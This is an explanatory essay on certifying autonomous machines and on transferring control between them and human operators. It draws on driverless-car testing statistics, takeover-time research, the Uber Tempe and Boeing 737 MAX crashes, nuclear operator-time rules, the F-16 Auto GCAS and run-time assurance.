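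The main advantage of a safety case is that its argument is explicit, which makes it easier to criticise than a mileage figure. But a safety case can also be written as a formality, so it needs a reader who is trying to find its flaws. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, largely because the people who wrote it assumed that an aircraft with such a long service record was safe anyway.

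Staged release limits the harm while the evidence builds up. A company might first run its cars without a driver for 1 million miles. Even if they were ten times as deadly as human drivers, the chance of a death in this stage would be about 10%. If nobody reports an injury, the assessor can conclude with 95% confidence that the injury rate is no more than about four times the human rate. The company can then move on to 4 million miles, which, if also free of reported injuries, would be enough to show that the rate is no higher than the human one. Each stage transfers a little more control than the evidence so far strictly justifies, in order to gather evidence about the next stage.

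Kalra and Paddock similarly recommend regulations that adapt as the technology develops. The pump can be introduced more gradually because nurses can keep confirming doses throughout the first stage, whereas a passenger in a driverless car cannot approve each turn of the wheel.

### Formal verification and learned components

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program satisfies a stated property for every possible input, so it doesn't require long testing. NASA used to recommend it on a web page that Butler maintained, arguing that engineers have to develop life-critical systems with the most rigorous methods available because nobody can measure a reliability of one failure in a billion hours.

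A formal proof that software meets its requirements does not show that the requirements are adequate. Such a proof would probably have succeeded for the Mars Polar Lander's software, and the lander would still have crashed. Formal verification also restricts the design because, as Johnson and Butler warn in *Design for Validation*, it is practical only if engineers design the system for it from the start.

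Designing a system so that its reliability can be proven is especially difficult if part of it learns from examples. Programmers can turn a rule such as "brake if you would reach an obstacle in less than a second" into code and check the code against it. A neural network trained on pictures of roads has no line of code that corresponds to the rule. A working group that included Airbus, Thales, Renault and the French railways examined how this affects certification. Its paper, *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021), reports two basic differences from ordinary software: data rather than instructions determines what a learned component does, and training involves chance.

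The group derived seven challenges from these differences, including specifying the task, showing that the training data represents real conditions, and verifying the result. It considered only components that stop learning before they enter service, which it thought was a reasonable first step. Proving the reliability of a component that keeps learning in service would be even harder.

Researchers have proved properties of small neural networks, including an experimental system that helps aircraft avoid collisions. For larger systems, Sifakis and Harel propose "relative verification", in which engineers prove the ordinary software correct on the assumption that the learned parts work. For a car, engineers might prove that it always brakes in time for pedestrians it has recognised. Whether it recognises them remains a statistical question, so the billion-hour problem still applies to the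 part of the car most likely to fail.

Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, divide the machine differently. They define autonomy as making and acting on one's own decisions without human supervision, which puts them close to the transfer view, and then ask how anyone could certify that such a machine is reliable. Their framework has three layers:

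1. Reactions are the low-level control of the machine, such as keeping a car in its lane.
2. Rules are explicit requirements, such as traffic law.
3. Principles are more general priorities, which decide what to do when the rules conflict or don't fit the situation.

Separating the layers lets engineers use suitable evidence for each. They can test reactions in the laboratory and on the road, and use formal verification to check that the machine's decisions follow the rules. Human pilots likewise have to show both flying skill and knowledge of the regulations. Separate layers also help when a certifier needs to know why a machine did something. A car may break the speed limit because it has the limit wrong, in which case it needs better information, or because it has decided that speeding is the only way to avoid a crash, in which case it may need different principles.

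Fisher and colleagues don't claim that regulators can use the framework straight away. Most existing standards contain little about autonomy or uncertainty, and nobody can yet translate written standards directly into formal specifications that a program could check. Fisher and colleagues also describe certification as a legal assessment rather than a scientific one. A certificate shows that an independent body found a machine compliant with the regulations, which is useful but doesn't prove that the machine is reliable.

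### The dispute about unforeseen situations

Harel, Marron and Sifakis (2019), in *Autonomics*, think that even a very good statistical record would not be enough to prove reliability. Their example is a robot that parks cars. A customer might ask whether it would notice a child left in the back seat or a pet asleep under the car, and what it would do then. Millions of successful parkings don't show this if none involved a child or a pet. The developer has to convince people that the robot will behave well even in conditions nobody has thought of yet. These conditions can also occur together, so the number of possible combinations grows exponentially.

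Miles driven are a poor measure of how many situations a self-driving car has been tested in. A million miles on an empty motorway cover fewer situations than a thousand in a city centre. Favourable routes similarly improve a disengagement rate. Sifakis and Harel make the same objection to simulated miles and reject the idea that a low risk per simulated mile nearly guarantees safety. Software testers can measure what share of the code they have run, but nobody has a comparable measure of the share of driving situations a car has been tested in.

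Developers reply that a random sample works without such a measure. If the test miles resemble future miles, unforeseen situations are about as common in both, so the crash rate already includes their effect. This is correct, and it is the best argument for counting crashes on real roads. But a sample covers rare situations only in proportion to how often they occur, so something that happens once in a billion miles will probably not appear in 100 million. The assumption that future miles will resemble the test miles is also weakest just after an update or a move to a new city.

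They can also point out that nobody demands such proof from people. A driving test takes less than an hour and doesn't cover rare hazards such as landslides or escaped horses. Sifakis and Harel answer that people have common sense. They cite a report of an autopilot that mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light, which no human driver would do, because people know that traffic lights don't hang in the sky. After watching half an hour of good driving, an examiner can assume much more about how a person understands the world than about how a machine does.

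Waymo has tested its software on rare and deadly situations by simulating fatal crashes that had occurred in Chandler, Arizona. In results published in 2021, the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These simulations are more informative about deaths than ordinary miles are, but they cover only crashes that human drivers had, so they wouldn't include one caused by an error human drivers don't make, such as mistaking the moon for a traffic light.

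A rule that kept a safer car off the road until someone had proved it safer would also let people die. More than 30,000 people a year were dying on American roads when Kalra and Paddock wrote. Harel and colleagues call for a new engineering foundation but give no date for it, and the robotaxi record on injuries suggests that developers were right not to wait. But this became clear only after the cars had driven without a human driver for tens of millions of miles, and the record could just as easily have shown that they were worse than human drivers.

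Sifakis and Harel accept self-certification by manufacturers only as a stopgap, and they doubt that engineers will ever have as much confidence in autonomous systems as they have in airliners. They would therefore limit the ambition for total autonomy and divide the work between people and machines. Yet they call it "a very risky idea" to have a driver supervise a car that is driving itself. When the car asks for help, the driver needs enough information and time to understand the situation and act.

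## Can people take control back in time?

A person who hands a task to a machine often remains the fallback. A hospital that lets an infusion pump set doses alone will probably still expect a nurse to take over when the pump fails, and the designer of a Level 3 car expects the same of the driver. Safety then depends on two transfers of control, one to the machine and one back to the person. People can choose a convenient time for the first, but the second usually comes when something has already gone wrong.

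### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, is the classic account of why the second transfer is difficult. It deals mostly with chemical plants and similar processes. The paper begins with designers who regard operators as unreliable and try to remove them from the system. These designers automate whatever they can and leave operators an arbitrary collection of tasks that they couldn't work out how to automate. The leftover tasks usually include dealing with faults, which is harder than running the plant on a normal day.

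Manual skills fade without use, so an operator who has only watched an automated plant for years may handle it like a beginner. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level in a few smooth actions, while a beginner overshoots and corrects, making the output swing around its target. The operator will then also find it hard to tell whether the swings come from the fault or from their own corrections. Bainbridge mentions a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, which later generations would not have.

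The operator also lacks up-to-date knowledge of what the plant is doing. People who ran a plant by hand might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. Someone who responds to an alarm in an automated plant doesn't have that time, so they have to make any quick decision with very little information.

Operators can't realistically watch a machine constantly, because even highly motivated people can't keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on something that hardly ever changes. An alarm can alert them to a problem, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't ensure attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A good automatic controller can also mask a fault by compensating for it until it is too large to control, which is why Bainbridge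 wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

Making a machine more reliable can therefore make its human fallback less reliable. The nurses see about three wrong doses a day with the worse of the two infusion pumps, but only one about every five weeks with the better one. If four nurses share the work, each will encounter a wrong dose from the better pump about every 20 weeks. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training their operators.

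### How quickly drivers take over

Researchers have measured the second transfer most thoroughly in driving. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies covering 4,556 participants. Only five of the studies used real cars. In a typical study, a person sits in a simulator while the car drives itself, often reading or using a phone. Then the person gets a signal to take over or a hazard appears, and the experimenters measure the time until the person brakes, steers or presses a button.

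People took an average of 2.72 seconds to take back control across all groups and conditions. Group averages ranged from 0.69 seconds to almost 20, though the slowest group had a 60-second countdown and no reason to hurry. The table shows how much various changes raised or lowered the average time in studies that compared them directly.

| Change | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available | +1.35 s |
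| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand, rather than alert with no other task | +1.19 s |
| Looking at something else, hands free | +0.29 s |
| A takeover request, rather than none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover, rather than the first | −1.00 s |
| Request by sound or vibration, rather than only by sight | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes and for the type of request come from five studies or fewer. Drivers take over more slowly when they have more time, but this is less worrying than it looks because they use some of that time to check their mirrors and adjust their seating position. An earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton, which Zhang and colleagues summarise, found average takeover times of 1.14 seconds when drivers had 3 seconds available and 3.04 seconds when they had 7. Drivers with the longer warning still had about twice as much time left.

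The average of 2.72 seconds is well under a 7-second warning, but accidents happen to the slowest drivers. If individual times have a standard deviation of 1 second and follow a log-normal distribution, which has the long upper tail typical of reaction times, about one driver in 430 will need more than 7 seconds. The real share could be higher, because the studies excluded drivers who never reacted from their averages. Zhang and colleagues warn that their results can't show how long a time budget has to be for safety.

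They also measured only how soon drivers acted, not how soon they understood the situation. Some of the studies found that drivers with little time reacted quickly but dangerously, by braking or steering too hard. One review of 11 studies considered less than 7 seconds too short for a fully distracted driver, and another of 17 studies considered 10 seconds adequate. Liang (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, credits Zhang and colleagues with showing that longer time budgets both lengthen takeover times and improve performance. Longer budgets probably do improve performance, but the evidence for this comes from the smaller reviews, since the meta-analysis didn't measure it.

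### Drivers who watch the obstacle and hit it

Drivers can look at a hazard without understanding that they need to act. In a Volvo experiment reported in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), 106 people supervised a car with highly reliable but imperfect automation on a test track. After 30 minutes, the vehicle in front moved out of the lane to reveal a stationary car or a garbage bag, and the driver had to intervene. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and some drivers also received explicit instructions about the system's limits. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the object.

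With so few drivers, the true rate could be anywhere from 19% to 39%. Some drivers may also have thought a garbage bag not worth avoiding, so the 28% may overstate how many would have hit something dangerous. These drivers were not distracted in the ordinary sense. Victor and colleagues conclude that they expected the car to deal with the object and didn't realise they had to act. They recommend that designers either not rely on the driver at all or make it unmistakable that the driver is in charge and the system only assists.

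The simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* also found that people made their first relevant manoeuvre later, and came closer in time to a collision, when the automation was driving than when they drove themselves. The time they took to first look at a hazard differed significantly in only one type of event, possibly by chance. Most manual drivers acted before a hazard fully developed, which is difficult for someone who is waiting to see whether the car will act first.

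### Tempe, second by second

The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe had a safety driver precisely so that someone could take control back. The US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and an inward-facing camera:

| Seconds before impact | Car | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Travels at 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
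| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Classifies her as an unknown, stationary object | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown object | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, not on a collision course | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Finds an unknown object partly in its lane and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
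| 1.2 | Finds a bicycle fully in its path and detects an emergency, but suppresses braking | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still suppresses braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gentle slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Returns control to the driver | Starts to steer left |
| 0 | Hits the pedestrian at 39 mph | Brakes 0.7 seconds later |

Whenever the software reclassified the pedestrian, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It therefore kept treating her as a new object as she steadily crossed the road. Its designers had also not planned for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber's drivers occasionally encountered them and trained for them.

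The preliminary account that Wheeler relied on left out how the emergency rules worked. The software could brake hard, decelerating at up to 0.71 g, but it first suppressed braking for one second in case the emergency was a false alarm or the driver took over. If braking within its limits could still prevent a crash after that second, it would brake as hard as those limits allowed. Otherwise, it would only sound an alert and slow down gently. Uber had therefore left the driver the emergencies that were too severe for the software, a clear example of Bainbridge's leftover tasks, and the car gave no signal when one began.

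The alert came 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for the driver to take over. Even the fastest group in the takeover studies needed an average of 0.69 seconds. About 19 minutes earlier, the driver had received an alert that the system was disengaging, and she took control 3 seconds later. That is close to the average in the meta-analysis, so she could evidently respond when an alert came early enough.

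An attentive driver could probably have prevented the crash without any alert. The NTSB estimates that the driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond if she had been paying attention. The car needed about 70 feet to stop from 44 mph under full braking, and at that speed it traveled 70 feet in 1.1 seconds. The driver looked up at about the last moment when instant full braking could have stopped the car in time.

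She had been streaming a television show and had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds straight. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. It also called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, which means paying too little attention to an automated system because it rarely fails. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. Uber instructed its drivers to keep watching, with their hands hovering above the wheel and a foot above the brake.

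### The Boeing 737 MAX

The pilots of the two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft that crashed in October 2018 and March 2019 were flying by hand, were not distracted, and had minutes to respond. But they could not overcome a small automated function called MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down by moving the stabiliser, the adjustable surface at the tail. MCAS acted if a sensor showed that the nose was too high relative to the airflow, and a false reading from one of the two sensors was enough to trigger it.

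Pilots could counteract MCAS with switches on the control wheel. If the sensor still gave a high reading 5 seconds after they released the switches, MCAS moved the stabiliser again. To stop it for good, they had to disconnect the stabiliser's motor with two cutout switches. They then had to adjust the stabiliser by turning a wheel by hand.

Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted movement of the stabiliser, act immediately, need no exceptional skill or strength, and follow the procedure they had memorised. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), these assumptions were consistent with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration. Boeing also had pilots try out the failure in a simulator, but the test reproduced only the stabiliser's movement, not the faulty sensor that might cause it. On the actual flights,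 the faulty sensor also made the control column shake, as it does to warn of a stall, and set off alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

On this basis, Boeing classified the failure as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". The classification determined how reliable the equipment had to be. On the scale aviation engineers commonly use, a major failure may occur up to once in 100,000 flight hours, and a catastrophic one up to once in a billion. By assuming that pilots would take control back, Boeing accepted a requirement that could be 10,000 times weaker than the one for a catastrophic failure.

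According to the flight recorders, MCAS pushed the nose down for 10 seconds shortly after the Lion Air flight left Jakarta. The crew counteracted it, but MCAS acted again about 5 seconds later. The crew then extended the wing flaps, which kept MCAS from acting for almost two minutes. After they retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew counteracted it each time, but not fully in the last few cases, and the aircraft crashed into the sea with 189 people on board.

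On the Ethiopian Airlines flight, MCAS first pushed the nose down for 9 seconds, and the captain began to counteract it 3 seconds after the push ended. MCAS pushed again 5 seconds after he stopped. The crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them to turn off the motor that MCAS controlled, but the aircraft was still out of balance, so they had to keep pulling on the control column to stay level. Half a minute before the crash, the motor was working again, apparently because someone had switched it back on. The pilots briefly moved the nose up twice, and 5 seconds later MCAS pushed it down for the last time. All 157 people on board died.

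These pilots were fast by the standard of takeover studies. Their hands were on the controls throughout, and they responded to the aircraft's movements within seconds. They had much more trouble working out what was causing the movements while several alarms pointed to other problems. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manual before the first crash, and according to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, the company had rejected the idea of an MCAS indicator light.

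On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, a different crew faced the same fault and landed safely. After several nose-down pushes, the captain turned off the motor with the cutout switches, turned it back on, saw the problem return, and turned it off again. This test wasn't part of the official procedure. It illustrates the argument of *The ironies of human factors (2025)* that engineers often treat variation in human behaviour as a liability, although their own procedures and automation depend on it. But a designer can't count on every crew to improvise well.

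The NTSB found that none of the three crews, including the one that landed, responded as the safety analysis had assumed. According to AVweb's *NTSB Addresses Unexpected Pilot Behavior, Multiple Alarms*, NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt emphasised that the report didn't analyse the accident pilots' actions. The NTSB also relied on preliminary accident reports, but its criticism of the safety analysis method doesn't depend on those details. It wanted manufacturers to use better tools to check their assumptions about pilots, and to consider all the alerts that a failure can cause.

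### Monitoring, warnings and training

People who defend human fallback can point out that both companies made avoidable mistakes. Uber had cameras in its cars but rarely reviewed the recordings, and five months before the crash it had cut the crew from two people to one. After the crash, it put a second person back in the car and installed a camera system that alerts the driver and notifies a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds.

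Such a system would probably have helped in Tempe. If it had sounded an alarm after 3 seconds, the driver would have heard it about 3 seconds before the impact, leaving her roughly 2 seconds to look up, see the pedestrian and brake fully. More importantly, it would have gone off at least six times in the preceding three minutes, and she might have put the phone away. But monitoring has limits. In the Volvo experiment, a camera would have found nothing wrong with most of the drivers who crashed, because eye movements reveal where people look but not what they expect to have to do.

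De Winter tested the opposite arrangement in a simulator study with 91 participants. The person remains the main driver, and the automation takes over only if an eye tracker detects distraction. The person stays in practice and aware of the road, while the computer watches for rare events, a task people do badly. This avoids most of Bainbridge's ironies, but it gives up the main attraction of a self-driving car because someone still has to drive.

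Longer warnings have a different drawback, because they require the machine to predict its own failures reliably, when handing control to the driver was supposed to make up for its unreliability. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers Level 3 lane-keeping systems, gives drivers at least ten seconds to answer most takeover requests before the car starts to stop itself. At 130 km/h, a car covers 361 metres in that time. A system can easily give this much notice of the end of a motorway, which is on the map. To give the same notice of an object on the road, it would have to detect the object from 361 metres away and recognise at that distance that it needed the driver's help. The Uber car first detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact.

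Training seems to help, since drivers took over about 1 second faster the second time. But in the studies the second takeover came soon after the first, whereas in a dependable car it might come years later. Bainbridge recommended regular practice, either by hand during each shift or in a simulator, and thought that well-practised responses could give the operator time to work out what was wrong. She also recognised that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training for such faults has to teach general strategies. Airlines can afford regular simulator sessions, but private car owners seem unlikely to attend them.

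Even knowing the right procedure may not be enough. After the Lion Air crash, the Federal Aviation Administration ordered airlines to include the cutout procedure for this failure in their flight manuals. The Ethiopian crew evidently knew about the cutout switches, but by the time they used them, the aircraft was so far out of balance that flying it was hard work.

### A safe stop without a person

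The remaining option is for the machine to reach a safe state by itself, as Level 4 cars must, for example by pulling over and stopping. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown for any process where it is simple and cheap. A person may still take over, but only after the car has stopped, when there is time to find out what happened.

A car that can stop safely by itself doesn't need a person to take over urgently, but its stops must be reliable. That can be easier to show than reliable driving. Suppose, with invented figures, that a car has to make a safe stop once every 10,000 miles and that one stop in 1,000 goes dangerously wrong. A stop will then fail once every 10 million miles on average. By the calculation for failure-free tests, 3,000 successful stops with no failures would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than one in 1,000. A developer can carry out that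 many on a test track, provided they represent the conditions in which the car will have to stop on the road.

The calculation covers only problems that the car detects. If it misses one in 100, an undetected problem will occur once every million miles, ten times as often as a failed stop. The Uber software reported no sensor or system failures on the night of the crash. It was wrong about the pedestrian but did not detect its error, so a safe-stop function triggered by a fault report would never have started.

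Pulling over to stop can also be the wrong thing to do. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and the taxi tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over was part of the car's safety design, but it depended on the software correctly locating the pedestrian.

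Some machines cannot stop safely. An aircraft in the air has to keep flying, as Bainbridge noted, so either the automation or the pilots must stabilise it. The infusion pump is an intermediate case. If it switched off, the patient's blood pressure could fall dangerously, so its fallback might be to continue the last dose a nurse or doctor confirmed and sound an alarm. If that dose was still safe, this could give the nurse several minutes to check the patient before deciding on a new one.

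## Machines that must act before a person can react

A nurse may have minutes to deal with a failed infusion pump, but the pilot of a fighter aircraft that is diving towards the ground has seconds. The time budget is the time between the first sign of a hazard and the last moment at which action can prevent harm. A person can only be the one who prevents it if

time to detect + understand + decide + act < time budget

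An aircraft 450 metres above the ground and descending at 300 metres a second will hit the ground in 1.5 seconds. Drivers in the takeover studies needed 2.72 seconds on average, so a pilot who reacted at that pace would be more than a second too late.

In fact, the aircraft is already lost, because the time budget ends when recovery becomes impossible, not at impact:

time budget = (height − height lost during recovery) / rate of descent

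If the pilot pulls up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity), the upward acceleration is at most 39 metres per second squared, because gravity cancels one of the five. Stopping a descent of 300 metres per second then takes at least 300² / (2 × 39) metres, or about 1,150. To have 1.5 seconds before the pull-up must begin, the pilot would need to be at about 1,600 metres, more than five seconds from impact.

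### Thirty minutes in a nuclear control room

Reactor operators usually have far more time to react than pilots, but Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) still expects safety systems to start automatically if a fault needs a response within about 30 minutes. The plant should then stay safe for about that long without human help, according to ONR's 2024 guide for its inspectors, *Early initiation of safety systems*.

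ONR bases the 30-minute rule on the view that people are most likely to make mistakes just after something goes wrong, when they are under stress and face many alarms they don't yet understand. The figure doesn't come from measurements of how long operators need. The rule requires designers to provide, for example, enough cooling water that operators don't have to hurry.

A designer works through four steps before counting on an operator's action in the main safety analysis. Timing starts at the first indication in the control room that a safety system is needed.

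1. Estimate when the operators will have detected the fault, diagnosed it and planned a response.
2. Start the action at that time or at 30 minutes, whichever is later.
3. Add the time the action takes.
4. Check that the operators finish before the last moment at which the safety system can start and still make the plant safe.

Suppose the operators are ready after 12 minutes and need 8 more to act. They would probably finish after 20 minutes, but the designer can count on them to have finished only after 38. The designer can therefore rely on them if the safety system must start within 50 minutes. If it must start within 35, the designer has to automate the action or justify an exception, even though the operators would probably finish with 15 minutes to spare.

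ONR allows exceptions. A crane driver who hears an alarm may need much less than 30 minutes to act, because the driver is already in control and the right response is always to stop.

The American rules have a similar origin. In 1978, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) identified a need for time limits because existing plants relied on operators for some responses. NRC's *Item B-17* gives the example of reactors whose operators had to switch the emergency cooling system to recirculation by hand after a pipe broke. The size of the break determined how soon they had to do this.

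The American Nuclear Society (ANS) wrote a standard for such cases, ANSI/ANS-58.8. An early edition, *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984), set criteria for deciding whether an operator could perform an action or an automatic system had to. The standard's delays for a single action can range from about 7 minutes for fairly common events to 26 minutes for the most serious. The current edition, *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), also covers how to validate and track these times.

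British operators keep some authority during the 30 minutes, mainly to add protection by starting a safety system early or trying to restore one that has failed. The design should not let them switch off a system that is correctly responding to a continuing demand. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island supports this restriction. Operators there wrongly believed that the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling water that had started automatically, and part of the core melted.

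The restriction makes sense for reactors because unnecessary cooling usually does little harm, but the same restriction could be fatal on an aircraft. The pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, needed to be able to stop MCAS when a false sensor reading triggered it.

### The last second and a half of a dive

The US Air Force first tried to stop pilots from flying into the ground by warning them. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations* (Griffin, Turner and colleagues, 2012) explains that warnings had to come early enough for the pilot to react, so they often came when there was no real danger, and pilots learned to ignore them. Pilots missed other warnings because they were overloaded, disoriented or unconscious. Extra training didn't prevent the crashes either.

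The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), Lockheed Martin and NASA developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, which takes over the controls. It locates the aircraft on a digital terrain map and finds the highest ground ahead. It continuously predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled its wings level and pulled up at 5 g. When that path comes within a small safety margin of the terrain, Auto GCAS performs the manoeuvre, then returns control to the pilot once the aircraft will clear the ground. Because it predicts the recovery as well as the dive, it can wait until just before recovery becomes impossible.

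Its designers followed three rules, in order of priority:

1. Do no harm: the system must not cause an accident.
2. Do not interfere: it must not keep pilots from carrying out their mission.
3. Prevent collisions with the ground.

If preventing a collision would conflict with either of the other rules, the system stays inactive. It doesn't intervene during landing or aerial refuelling, or when a component it depends on has failed. The FAA VAIL project's *GCAS Introduction* explains that preventing collisions ranks last because pilots will turn off a system that constantly interferes. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) reports that, during development, one pilot said a single false "fly-up" would probably be enough.

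The designers needed to define a nuisance activation. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles, pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable, and rated the timing and their anxiety. From this, researchers set a limit of 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which the aircraft could recover. An activation after that limit doesn't count as a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up. An aircraft descending at 300 metres a second loses 450 metres in that time, which is the difference between the 1,600 and 1,150 metres in the example above.

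In May 2016, an F-16 student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g over Arizona. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, told him three times over the radio to recover. The instructor understood the danger in time but couldn't control the student's aircraft. The aircraft's automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) began the recovery at about the time of the third call, and the aircraft levelled out less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The student regained consciousness during the manoeuvre and pulled up harder, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*.

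Lockheed Martin credits Auto GCAS with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since late 2014. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, and an earlier AFRL announcement gives 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, with the latest confirmed save in July 2020. The totals probably differ because the pages date from different times. All three come from the system's developers, and counting a save requires a judgement about what would otherwise have happened. But Auto GCAS acts so late that few of these pilots are likely to have recovered without it. The counts leave out false activations, so they can't be used to work out how often the system intervened unnecessarily. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy also plans to install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers.

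### Run-time assurance

Auto GCAS is an example of run-time assurance, in which a monitor watches the main controller and a backup controller takes over if the main controller's next command would put the machine in danger. The main controller may be a pilot, a neural network or another program too complex to verify fully. The monitor and the backup are usually simple enough for engineers to verify thoroughly.

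The switching condition depends on what counts as a safe state. It isn't enough that nothing has gone wrong yet. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. A state is safe only if the backup could take over from there and keep the machine within its limits from then on. Before each command, the monitor predicts the state it would lead to:

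- If that state is safe, the machine carries out the command.
- Otherwise, the backup takes over.

A delivery robot heading for a wall at 4 metres a second, and able to brake at 2 metres per second squared, needs 4² / (2 × 2) = 4 metres to stop. The monitor checks every tenth of a second, in which the robot travels 0.4 metres. At 4.5 metres from the wall, the monitor lets the robot continue because it will still have enough room to stop at the next check, 4.1 metres from the wall. At 4.1 metres, continuing would leave only 3.7 metres at the next check, so the backup applies the brakes and the robot stops 10 centimetres from the wall.

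If the robot starts in a safe state, every step either leads to another safe state or puts the backup in charge, which keeps the robot safe. This proof holds however bad the main controller is, so engineers don't need a billion hours of testing to rule out dangerous commands from it, and they can update it without repeating the proof. This approach is the best answer so far to proving reliability in advance, but it works only for dangers that a monitor can recognise.

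The proof applies to a model of the machine, and the real machine may behave differently. If the robot's brakes are wet and slow it at only 1.5 metres per second squared, it needs 5.3 metres to stop and hits the wall. Engineers can allow for such errors with a larger margin, but then the backup takes over more often. The right margin depends on the machine. False alarms are a minor problem for lift doors, which can reopen, but they could make pilots turn off Auto GCAS.

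Bad information is a more serious limit. A monitor that uses the same cameras and software as the main controller may miss the same pedestrian. In Tempe, even a perfectly verified braking rule could have failed if it had relied on the Uber car's software to recognise the pedestrian.

The monitor also enforces only the limits someone has specified. A maximum dose would stop an infusion pump from giving a huge overdose, but not from giving a permitted dose that is wrong for the patient. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) similarly criticizes earlier work for focusing mainly on dangers such as collisions. A command can be safe for the next few seconds and still leave the vehicle unable to finish its journey without exceeding its remaining budget or entering a restricted area.

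Monitors can also conflict, for example if the only way to avoid the ground is to enter a no-fly zone. Hobbs and colleagues add that run-time assurance adds complexity and more parts that can fail, and they advise against it where a simple controller could do the whole job.

### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is a US air-defence system that can identify, track and fire at incoming missiles and aircraft automatically. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, one destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April, another destroyed a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. Soldiers were supervising both batteries.

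The British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that Patriot had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The Tornado's identification signal wasn't working, and the battery didn't have its full communications equipment. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The inquiry thought that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

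The crew had very little information to check the machine's classification against. Slow reactions were not the problem, because a minute is more than 20 times the average takeover time in the driving studies. ONR similarly warns its inspectors that available time is never the only influence on operators' performance and may not be the main one.

In 2005, the Defense Science Board reviewed Patriot's performance and found that the batteries had worked largely automatically and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. This approach suited the heavy missile attacks that the designers had expected. In Iraq, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software had mistaken only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false targets, compared with nine real ones. The Board recommended more operator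 involvement and control.

But more control helps only if operators know how to use it. Bainbridge rejected the belief that automation reduces the need for training, and so does *Myths of automation and their implications for military procurement* (Hoffman, Sarter and colleagues, 2018). One of its co-authors, John Hawley, spent years studying Patriot crews.

### Authority before, during and after the action

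People can have authority over a fast machine even if they can't react in time. They can set its limits before it acts, stop it while it acts, or review what it did and change the machine for next time.

| Machine | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety system | Designers and regulators settle which faults will start it | Operators can start it early but can't switch it off while it is needed and working | Operators take over, usually after 30 minutes or more |
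| Auto GCAS | The pilot chooses the level of protection or turns the system off | The pilot can interrupt the manoeuvre | Engineers can study the recorded data |
| Patriot in 2003 | Commanders chose the operating mode and the rules for firing | The crew had about a minute to hold fire | Inquiries recommended changes |

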